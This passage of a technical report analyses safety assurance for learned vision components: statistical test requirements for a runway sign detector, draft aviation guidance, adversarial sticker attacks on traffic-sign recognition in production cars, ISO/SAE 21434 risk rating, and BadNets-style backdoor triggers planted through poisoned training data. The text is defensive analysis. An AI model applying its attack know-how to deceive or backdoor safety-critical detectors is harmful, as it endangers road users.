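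The case study treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, but a warning can also be missing because the network did not find the sign, even when every device works. Pai corrects the tree by adding the network to it. This departs from normal practice, which includes hardware failures but not errors in conventional software. The revised tree therefore has a probability for the network but none for the program that issues the warning.

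### Twelve images for one warning

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The software uses a window of twelve images over that time, or about ten images a second.

It confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Seven or more misses therefore mean no warning. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

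P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other terms raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would therefore miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate. The total reaches the allowed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124.

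With a lower confirmation threshold, the system could use a worse network, but it would also give more false warnings. The table shows this for a network that reports a nonexistent sign in 10 per cent of images, again assuming independent errors. The 10 per cent figure is invented.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the objective | False confirmations in windows without a sign |
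|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 1 in 230 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1 in 1,850 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 1 in 20,000 |

Ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 such windows. With a threshold of six, this network would give a false warning in about one taxi operation in four, and crews would soon ignore its warnings. Pai considers only scenes that contain a sign, and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.

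Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19, using a Poisson distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. Under the binomial formula, the probability of missing a sign with these values would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

### Requirements for the network

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which leaves a margin below 0.124. On the test data, this means a recall of at least 0.9. The higher figure becomes the limit for the generalisation error, the network's error rate over all the inputs it could meet in use. Nobody can measure that directly, so a team has to estimate it from a sample. To find out how large the sample must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality:

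n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In this formula, n is the number of independent test images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to half the margin, 0.012, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. A team that used the whole margin would need about 6,600 images, because doubling ε divides n by four.

Hoeffding's inequality holds regardless of how the errors are distributed, so it requires more images than most cases need. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which gives about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 0.1 and the same ε and δ. Pai also suggests using the inequality to choose the size of the training set. However, this form of the inequality holds only for a network fixed before sampling, so it does not apply to the training images, which helped determine the network.

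Another requirement limits the share of misses in a window to 0.187. Pai obtains this by adding one standard deviation (1.04 misses) to the mean (1.2 misses) and dividing by twelve. The limit therefore permits two misses per window. But a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 has three or more misses in 11 per cent of windows, and most of those windows still lead to a warning. A team would have to decide whether the limit applies to every window or to the average.

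### Misses that come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show nearly the same scene, so low sun that hides the sign in the first probably hides it in the other eleven. Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent and uses the binomial model only to set requirements. Verification has to use realistic image sequences. Pai defends the model by arguing that random misses lie between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from random misses describe the worst tolerable case.

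This defence does not hold for the requirements on single images, which have the same weakness as Hawkins's figure of 95 per cent of frames. If one approach in 100 is in low sun, and the network misses the sign in 60 per cent of images there and 9.5 per cent elsewhere, its average miss rate is still 0.1, as required. But in low sun the system would fail to confirm two signs out of three, and overall it would miss about 0.7 per cent of signs, more than thirty times the limit.

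Only the requirement that directly limits missed signs would exclude such a network. Pai includes it among the requirements to verify, so the full set is sound, but a team that checked only recall could approve the network.

There are also practical reasons to test whole approaches. To be independent, the 26,393 images must come from about as many separate approaches. A team that has recorded that many approaches could run the complete sequences through the component and count the missed signs. It would need about 15,000 approaches without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a miss is below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

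A component has to be considerably better than the limit to pass this test reliably. If its true probability of missing a sign is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, it has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. A plan that allows one miss needs about 23,700 approaches, and the same component then passes about two times in three. The team must choose the plan before testing, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence figure.

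### Hours without a failure

For a function that works continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours. If the failure rate is constant and no failure occurs in T hours, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/T. This is why demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 3,400 years of testing without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to about 6.3/T.

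| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One unit running without a break | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The first row corresponds to a minor failure condition in aviation, and the last to the lower end of the SIL 4 band.

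Accuracy per image does not convert directly into a rate per hour. At ten images a second, a miss rate of 0.1 amounts to 3,600 missed images for every hour in which a sign is in view, but the number of missed images does not determine how many warnings the crew fails to get. The rate of missed warnings is the number of signs per flight hour multiplied by the probability of missing a sign altogether. Two signs in a four-hour flight, each missed with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, give 10⁻⁴ missed warnings per flight hour. Both factors have to be estimated from realistic operation, because the number of signs depends on the airport and the probability of missing one depends on how missed images cluster.

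### Fleets, simulation and rare conditions

A fleet collects hours faster. At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights, which ten aircraft making three flights a day would complete in about eight months. The crews would not have to rely on the system during this time. But the system gives no warning when it misses a sign, so the team would have to find the misses by comparing its warnings with a map of the signs at each airport. The hours also count only if all the aircraft use the same version of the network. Ten aircraft that serve the same airport will keep passing the same few signs, often in similar light, so their approaches provide less evidence than the same number spread over more signs and conditions.

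Simulation can add far more hours of testing. A thousand computers that each run ten times faster than real time would complete 30 million hours in about four months. The resulting bound on the error rate applies only to the simulated airport. If the program does not reproduce the glare from wet tarmac, and the network fails in that glare, more simulated hours will not reveal the failure. Engineers therefore need tests at real airports to show that the network makes similar errors there and in simulation.

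A team can also test rare conditions more often than they occur in service. If one approach in 100 takes place in low sun, the team might allot half of the permitted miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to low sun. It then has to show that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of signs in low sun, which takes about 300 low-sun approaches without a miss. Collecting these in normal operation would take about 30,000 flights past a sign. However, ordinary approaches have to stay within the other half of the limit, and showing this by testing alone also takes about 30,000 approaches. Extra testing in low sun therefore saves effort only if the team has other grounds for trusting the network in ordinary light. The result also depends on the estimate of one in 100, because at an airport where low sun is three times as common, its contribution to the risk triples.

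### Where the probability comes from

Although a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, Pai can assign it a probability of failure, because the images vary:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability of meeting that input in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If 90 per cent of approaches are on clear days, 9 per cent in rain and 1 per cent in low sun, a network that is always wrong in low sun and right otherwise has a failure probability of 0.01. If the airline starts flying to an airport where 5 per cent of approaches are in low sun, the probability rises to 0.05 even though the network is unchanged. Pai therefore limits the result to the period and the operational design domain for which the distribution of inputs is stable.

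The bound holds only for inputs drawn from P(x), and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. An attacker who finds an alteration that makes the network miss a sign can apply it to a sign that every aircraft passes. The probability of a miss at that sign may then rise from below 1 in 5,000 to nearly 1, and 15,000 successful approaches are no evidence against this if nobody tried to deceive the network during them.

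Pai's derivation excludes most such cases by assuming that the camera works and is correctly mounted, that nothing else in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, that the data reach the network intact, and that the image-preparation software adds no adversarial transformations. Pai leaves robustness to future work and proposes reserving part of the permitted generalisation error for it, perhaps according to how often abnormal inputs cause failures. That could work for dirt on the lens, because engineers can observe how often it occurs, but the frequency of deliberate alterations depends on what attackers decide to do.

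### The dispute over statistical evidence

Engineers disagree about whether failure statistics belong in the assurance of safety software. DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, avoids failure probabilities by design. Developers instead follow a process that is more rigorous when a failure would be more severe, and aviation guidance grades that rigour by development assurance level. Ladkin writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical techniques could in theory handle such software, but Ladkin calls their use for safety-related software controversial.

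One objection is that software errors are systematic, so a program contains no chance process to measure. Pai's formula answers this fairly well, since the chance lies in the inputs. But any claim about the failure rate then depends on P(x), the distribution of those inputs. A team that misjudges how often low sun occurs will get a precise failure rate that is wrong for the airport in question. Someone also has to recognise every failure during the test.

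Another obstacle is that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by running a system, and opponents of statistical evidence can reasonably fear that a weak figure will replace careful development. But testing can demonstrate a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, and can meet other targets where a second barrier, such as the pilot, takes most of the responsibility. Supporters can also point out that a rigorous development process doesn't produce a failure rate. The belief that it makes failures rare enough comes from experience with programs that engineers could specify and review.

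Statistical evidence seems unavoidable for a learned detector. Reviewers cannot compare its parameters with a specification, so tests on representative data have to provide much of the evidence that would otherwise come from code review. Good test results alone would not justify using the detector, and some people in aviation would not accept it even if other evidence supported those results. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the European proposals, the pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A deep network that finds signs could well fit that description.

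Bayesian methods, which Pai plans to explore, combine test results with earlier evidence. If a team can justify treating its earlier evidence as equal to 10,000 successful approaches, it needs only about 5,000 more. Experience with a similar network at the same airports might justify part of that figure, but a record of careful development is very hard to express as a number of approaches.

### Aviation guidance in preparation

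Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a development assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for a learned component, and to require developers to connect the objective to the network's performance metrics. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on the corresponding guidance since 2019. The committee's main document, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. Parts of Pai's work have informed the committee's discussions.

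The document is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft, now with a publication date of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which does not describe a frozen network like Pai's.

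In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The consultation ran for three months. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists only the first proposal.

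That paper also describes the evidence EASA wants for a learned component. Developers have to show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, and link this to the aircraft's safety assessment. They also have to test the system for robustness, monitor it in service, and control how they collect, select and label data. Users need explanations that suit the situation, and the human role has to be one a person can carry out, since EASA does not consider it enough just to put a person "in the loop". The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

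EASA sorts AI systems by how they work with people. A sign warning would probably be Level 1 (assistance). Automatic braking under the pilot's supervision would probably be Level 2, where the system acts by itself under human oversight. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, contains the guidance for both levels. According to Pai, this guidance does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from a safety objective, or which metrics and values a team should use. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

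Neither project is finished, so a manufacturer that wanted to certify the sign detector today would have to agree with the authority on much of the evidence case by case. Deliberate attacks are covered separately, as in industrial and automotive standards. EUROCAE plans a report on information security for AI in aviation, which is also still a draft due at the end of 2026.

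## Altered traffic signs and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434

The failure probabilities that Pai derives hold only if nobody tampers with the signs. In 2017, researchers showed that a few black and white stickers could make a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered to make a learned component give a wrong output. Carmakers analyse such attacks with ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

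### Why small changes can mislead a network

Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It reports a stop sign if the total is above zero, and a clear photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5. Random noise that shifts each pixel by 0.01 typically changes the score by only about 0.01, because the shifts mostly cancel out. But if every pixel shifts by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.5. The detector then misses the sign, although a person would hardly notice the change.

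Deep networks are more complicated, but part of their weakness may have the same origin. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, write that it may come from how networks separate high-dimensional inputs, and not simply from poor training. If so, more training data would not remove it. The example also shows why an attacker may still easily deceive a network that handles random noise well.

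Someone who alters a real sign has less control than this. The change must be strong enough for a camera to register, stay within the sign's surface, and work at different distances, at different angles and in different light.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested whether an alteration would still work under these conditions. They trained one network to classify 17 common types of US sign, and it classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. A second network, for German signs with US stop signs added, reached 95.7 per cent. They had full access to both networks and designed alterations to make them classify a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

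For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car approaching from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and had classified an unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

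| Alteration | Network | Success from 15 fixed positions | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 67% | No result reported |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates understate the danger in one respect, because any wrong label endangers a car that should stop. With the abstract stickers, the German network labelled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit in twelve of the fifteen positions, as "keep right" in one, and correctly in only two.

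The experiment favoured the attacker in other respects. The researchers cropped each sign from the picture by hand, so the networks only had to classify it. With less careful cropping, the average success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70 per cent on the US network and 60 per cent on the German one, although 90 and 100 per cent of the labels, respectively, were wrong. The drive-by figure for the German network comes from only two recordings, so it is much less precise than it looks.

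### Tests on production cars

A car also has to find the sign in the scene. According to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), altered signs did not fool the object detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an extended version of their method could fool YOLO, the type of detector Hawkins chose for the ISO/PAS 8800 example. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier.

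Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested four production car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. The researchers used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because carmakers do not disclose their networks, the researchers designed each alteration on one of two public networks and checked whether it also worked on the cars. They tried each of the 30 resulting combinations of method, public network, car and sign three times.

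In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both signs, the alteration succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the papers that introduced the methods had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on networks other than the one used to design them. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

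However, an alteration that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The results show that these methods don't work on cars in general, but a manufacturer could not use three failed attempts as evidence that a particular car is safe.

### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars remember a sign and its position until they pass it.

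To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. A fake sign has to deceive the car only once. If each succeeds with probability q at each of n independent moments, the probabilities for the whole approach are

P(hidden throughout) = qⁿ

P(fake sign accepted) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.5 and n = 5, an attacker hides a real sign in about 3 per cent of approaches but gets a fake one accepted in about 97 per cent. The gap is smaller in practice because successive moments are not independent. However, Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent would hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory at most 6.6 per cent of the time, even if the attacker knew the network.

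But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Differences between the public networks and those in the cars probably matter too.

The low speed of the tests also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so each car had about 22 seconds to detect it. At 30 mph it would have had less than four. If an alteration has an independent 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10 per cent of the time at 5 mph, but about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph.

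Later results for fake signs agree with the argument about memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a success rate of 97 per cent on two production cars, with ten drives past the sign in each scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. Giving a car a longer memory thus makes real signs harder to hide but may make fake ones more effective.

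Both sets of tests on production cars measured success by what the car displayed to the driver, so they did not establish whether a car would drive through a junction or brake for a fake sign. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers braking in a simulator, where an altered stop sign delayed the automatic response.

### Inputs that break software and inputs that mislead it

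Clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes inputs that disrupt the execution of software from inputs that make intact software compute a wrong answer. A buffer overflow disrupts execution. For example, an image file might declare a size of 1,000 bytes but contain 5,000. If a program reserves memory for 1,000 bytes and copies all 5,000, it overwrites neighbouring memory, possibly with the attacker's instructions. A reviewer can find the missing length check, and a programmer can add it. ISO and the IEC refer readers to ordinary security standards for such attacks, including ISO/IEC 27001 and IEC 62443, which they consider equally applicable to AI systems.

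A neural network can misclassify a stop sign with stickers on it even when the camera takes an accurate picture and the software runs as the programmer intended. ISO and the IEC write that best practice and the existing standards for conventional systems are not sufficient for such inputs.

They advise developers to evaluate how an attack would affect functional safety before deciding on countermeasures. The effect depends heavily on the camera, the software that prepares the images and the rest of the system, as the tests on production cars confirm. Developers should also consider who the attackers and victims could be. If attackers could harm only themselves, omitting protection may be reasonable. That exemption cannot apply to an altered stop sign, because the victims would be other people.

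ISO and the IEC also consider practical attacks very likely, because adversarial examples usually work on several types of network. Results on production cars make this less certain, at least for attacks that hide signs using alterations designed on public networks. A note in Clause 8.5 adds that resilience against attacks can conflict with functional safety. For example, a filter that rejects suspicious signs could also reject a stop sign with ordinary graffiti, and the car would fail to stop even though nobody had attacked it.

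### A stop sign taken through ISO/SAE 21434

The method in ISO/SAE 21434 is the threat analysis and risk assessment, the security counterpart of the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. For Hawkins's stop-sign detector, for example, the team would first define the item under analysis as the camera, the image preparation, the network and the component that decides what the car does. It would then list each asset with the property that needs protection, in this case the integrity of the detector's output.

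The damage scenario is that the car drives into a junction without stopping and hits another car. The team rates the impact on road users from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the safety rating comes from ISO 26262. A collision that may kill somebody is S3 in that standard, so its safety impact is severe.

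The next step is to define the threat scenario, in which the detector's output loses its integrity because somebody has altered a stop sign. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) advise teams to name only the violated property here and leave the technique to the attack paths. An attacker could copy a published design, develop a new one for this model of car, or cover or steal the sign.

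Breier and Hou's rule for comparing attack paths is useful here, although they developed it for attacks on a car's electronics. A path makes another irrelevant if it causes at least the same damage and is no harder in any respect. Stealing a sign takes little time and no expertise, but a missing sign also affects human drivers, who may report it within hours, whereas they may ignore stickers that look like graffiti for months. The two paths therefore differ in their consequences, and the team has to analyse both.

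### Rating the feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate the feasibility of an attack, but an annex gives three example approaches. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a more difficult attack. In a dissertation on the security of automated and remotely driven vehicles, Ghosh applies this approach to a camera system that classifies objects, and gives putting tape on a traffic sign the easiest rating on every factor. The table compares this with an illustrative estimate for an attacker who must develop a new alteration for one model of car.

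| Factor | Points | Putting tape on a sign | Developing a new alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
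| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several such items 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 0, high | 27, very low |

The new alteration gets no points for knowledge because the attacker can buy the car and study it. If the work took only a month, the total would be 14 and the feasibility would be medium.

Once somebody publishes a working design, the attack's feasibility rises from very low to high, even though the car has not changed. Breier and Hou observe the same jump for attacks on hardware. They recommend rating a known attack by how feasible it is for someone who copies it, since cars can stay on the road for well over a decade.

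The second approach considers only how close the attacker must get. An attack over a network rates as high, one from an adjacent position as medium, one requiring local access as low and one requiring physical access as very low. The altered sign does not fit these categories well, because the attacker touches the sign but never the car. A team would have to rate the attack as very low if it counts this as physical access, but as medium if it regards the sign as adjacent to the car.

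The third approach uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists use to rate software flaws:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V is the attacker's position, C is the complexity of the attack, P is the access rights it requires, and U is whether a user has to take part. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any value of E up to 1.05 is rated very low, so Breier and Hou conclude that this approach gives every physical attack the lowest rating, whatever the design of the component.

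### From feasibility to treatment

If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility among them. Ghosh combines feasibility and impact with the formula

R = 1 + I × F

I is 0 for negligible impact, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. F is 0 for very low feasibility, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high. If a published design works on the car, the altered stop sign has severe impact and high feasibility, so its risk is 5, the maximum. If feasibility is very low instead, the formula gives the same sign a risk of 1, the minimum, and the example matrix in the standard gives 2.

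Pavlitska and colleagues reach an intermediate result for a similar case, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the resulting risk as high. They would reduce this risk by training the network to withstand physical alterations.

The standard also allows a team to avoid a risk, share it or retain it. To avoid the risk from altered signs, the manufacturer could leave stopping at junctions to the driver. It might share the risk through a contract with the detector's supplier. If it retains the risk, it has to record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor, for instance by watching for newly published attacks.

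A map of stop signs would reduce the risk from altered and stolen signs. But a map containing 98 per cent of all stop signs would leave more than 2 per cent of the original risk, because an attacker can choose a sign that is not on the map.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which was close to publication when Breier and Hou wrote, lets a team set a target for the feasibility that remains after such measures. If the target for altered signs were "low", the team would have to show that no published design works on the car and that an expert with ordinary equipment would need more than a month to develop a new one. That gives 17 points for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 23. The evidence would no longer hold once somebody published a working design.

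### Where the method fits badly

The idea of an asset causes most of the difficulty. Ghosh lists seven for the camera system, including the camera's view, the images, the computer and the software. A sticker attack leaves all the car's equipment intact, and the image still records the scene accurately. The attacker has changed the network's output without changing what the scene means to people. A team can list the detector's output as an asset, as Pavlitska and colleagues do, but it still has to work out where to put the protection.

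Many security measures for cars also assume that an attacker has to get into the vehicle or its networks. An authentication code can prove that an image came from the car's own camera, but not that the sign in it is genuine. The window-of-opportunity factor has little effect either, since signs stand unguarded beside public roads.

Ghosh argues that the standard is intended for a vehicle's electrical and electronic parts, not for objects in its surroundings. The dissertation therefore combines it with STPA-Sec, a security version of system-theoretic process analysis. STPA-Sec treats objects on the road as elements of the system, so analysts can ask directly what happens if an object's appearance is misleading. Ghosh also adds the AI's robustness to the feasibility factors. This would distinguish between two cars that face the same stickered sign, but someone would first have to measure the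 robustness of each car's AI.

The points also measure the effort of one attack, not how many cars it affects. If an alteration works on one car, it will probably work on every car that passes the sign with the same version of the network. For hardware, Breier and Hou ask separately whether a result extends beyond the attacked unit, and require stronger evidence if it does. The same question would be useful for a detector. The answer may differ between manufacturers, since in tests by Wang and colleagues, neither of the successful alterations worked on the other car that recognised stop signs.

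After an attack, the manufacturer can retrain the network with pictures of the altered sign, but it then has to repeat its safety tests, and another pattern may deceive the new version. This repair is much less certain than patching a buffer overflow, because the network has no single flaw to fix. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturer of the vulnerable car, which faces this problem.

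Analysts may also rate the same attack differently. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the car industry that the points give inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity in different ways. Ghosh gives 34 points to an attack that projects light into the lens and mistakenly rates its feasibility as medium, although anything from 25 points should rate as very low. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, want to reduce this dependence on assessors by calculating ratings from records such as configuration files and scan reports. They warn that a feasibility rating does not predict how often anyone will attempt an attack.

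A single rating may be too coarse. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured attacks on learned models for automated vehicles and could not express the attacker's effort as one risk value. They use four values, which an analyst has to interpret individually.

### Adversarial training and input filters

In adversarial training, developers include adversarial examples in the training data with the correct labels. In a common form, the training program looks for the parameters θ that minimise

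average over the training images of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The maximum is over all the alterations δ that the developers want the network to withstand. At each step, the program looks for the most damaging alteration of each image and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error that alteration causes.

The protection depends on which alterations the developers include in training. A network that has learned to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker changes a few hundred pixels completely. Developers of a sign detector would have to include stickers and posters seen from different distances and in different light. They also have to check that the network recognises unaltered signs as well as before.

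Input filters try to remove the alteration before the image reaches the network. ISO and the IEC mention several in Clause 8.5. MagNet detects adversarial examples and uses a second network to turn them back into normal images. Defense-GAN does something similar with a generative network, which produces images that resemble the training data. Simpler filters compress the image, reduce the number of brightness levels, or resize it at random so that an attacker cannot predict exactly what the network will receive.

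None of these filters is reliable by itself. ISO and the IEC report that researchers have found situations in which both MagNet and Defense-GAN fail, and that compression and random changes are not always sufficient. Combining several different networks does not always help either. An attacker can get around random changes by designing an alteration that works under most of the possible changes. Eykholt and colleagues similarly designed alterations to work across different distances and angles, and concluded that future defences should not rely on natural variation in the physical world. ISO and the IEC therefore advise developers to test these filters against attacks that take random transformations into account.

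A defence can look effective because the test attacks were not designed to get around it. The most useful tests come from people who know how the defence works and try to defeat it. Breier and Hou give hardware no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence exists. Under the same rule, a team rating the altered stop sign would give adversarial training no credit until testers had seriously tried to deceive the trained network, using the production camera at realistic speeds.

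### UN Regulation 155

Unlike ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in countries that apply it. Carmakers there need type approval, which is official permission to sell a type of vehicle. Breier and Hou explain that approval requires a cybersecurity management system (a set of processes for handling cyber risks) and a risk assessment for the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, the technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, is not legally binding on its own.

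Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer's assessment must consider. The examples Breier and Hou take from it all concern the car's own electronics: the extraction of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development, and the manipulation of electronic hardware. Still, given the published tests, a manufacturer whose car stops automatically at signs could hardly justify leaving altered signs out of an assessment of the whole vehicle.

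The team could, however, include altered signs in its analysis and still conclude that little needs doing. If it rates feasibility by the attacker's position and classifies an altered sign as a physical attack, the feasibility is very low and the risk is 2 out of 5, even if nobody has tested the detector. An example in the standard also uses impact and the attacker's position to set the rigour of the cybersecurity work. For a severe impact and a physical attack, it gives the second-lowest of four assurance levels. An approval authority that wants to know whether the car can withstand altered signs would therefore have to ask how the team chose its rating and what tests support it.

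## Poisoned training data and the controls of IEC 62443

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It lets an attacker add a new weakness to the network, whereas altering a traffic sign exploits weaknesses the network already has. For a safety function, the most dangerous result of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model otherwise works normally.

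IEC 62443, the series of security standards for industrial automation, contains controls over who may change a program or file. Most of these controls work equally well for training data and parameters, but none can show that a trained network has no backdoor.

### The BadNets experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who has an outside company train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on private test images is high enough. To find out whether a backdoor would survive this check, they trained a traffic-sign detector on 8,612 US images with three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of some images with a picture about the size of a sticky note on the sign, and labelled the stop signs among these copies "speed limit". They did not change the network's design.

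| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, but this was only one sign.

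The network with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs, which the average accuracy does not show. A user who set a minimum accuracy for each class might therefore have rejected it. But in the same study, backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits raised the error rate on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

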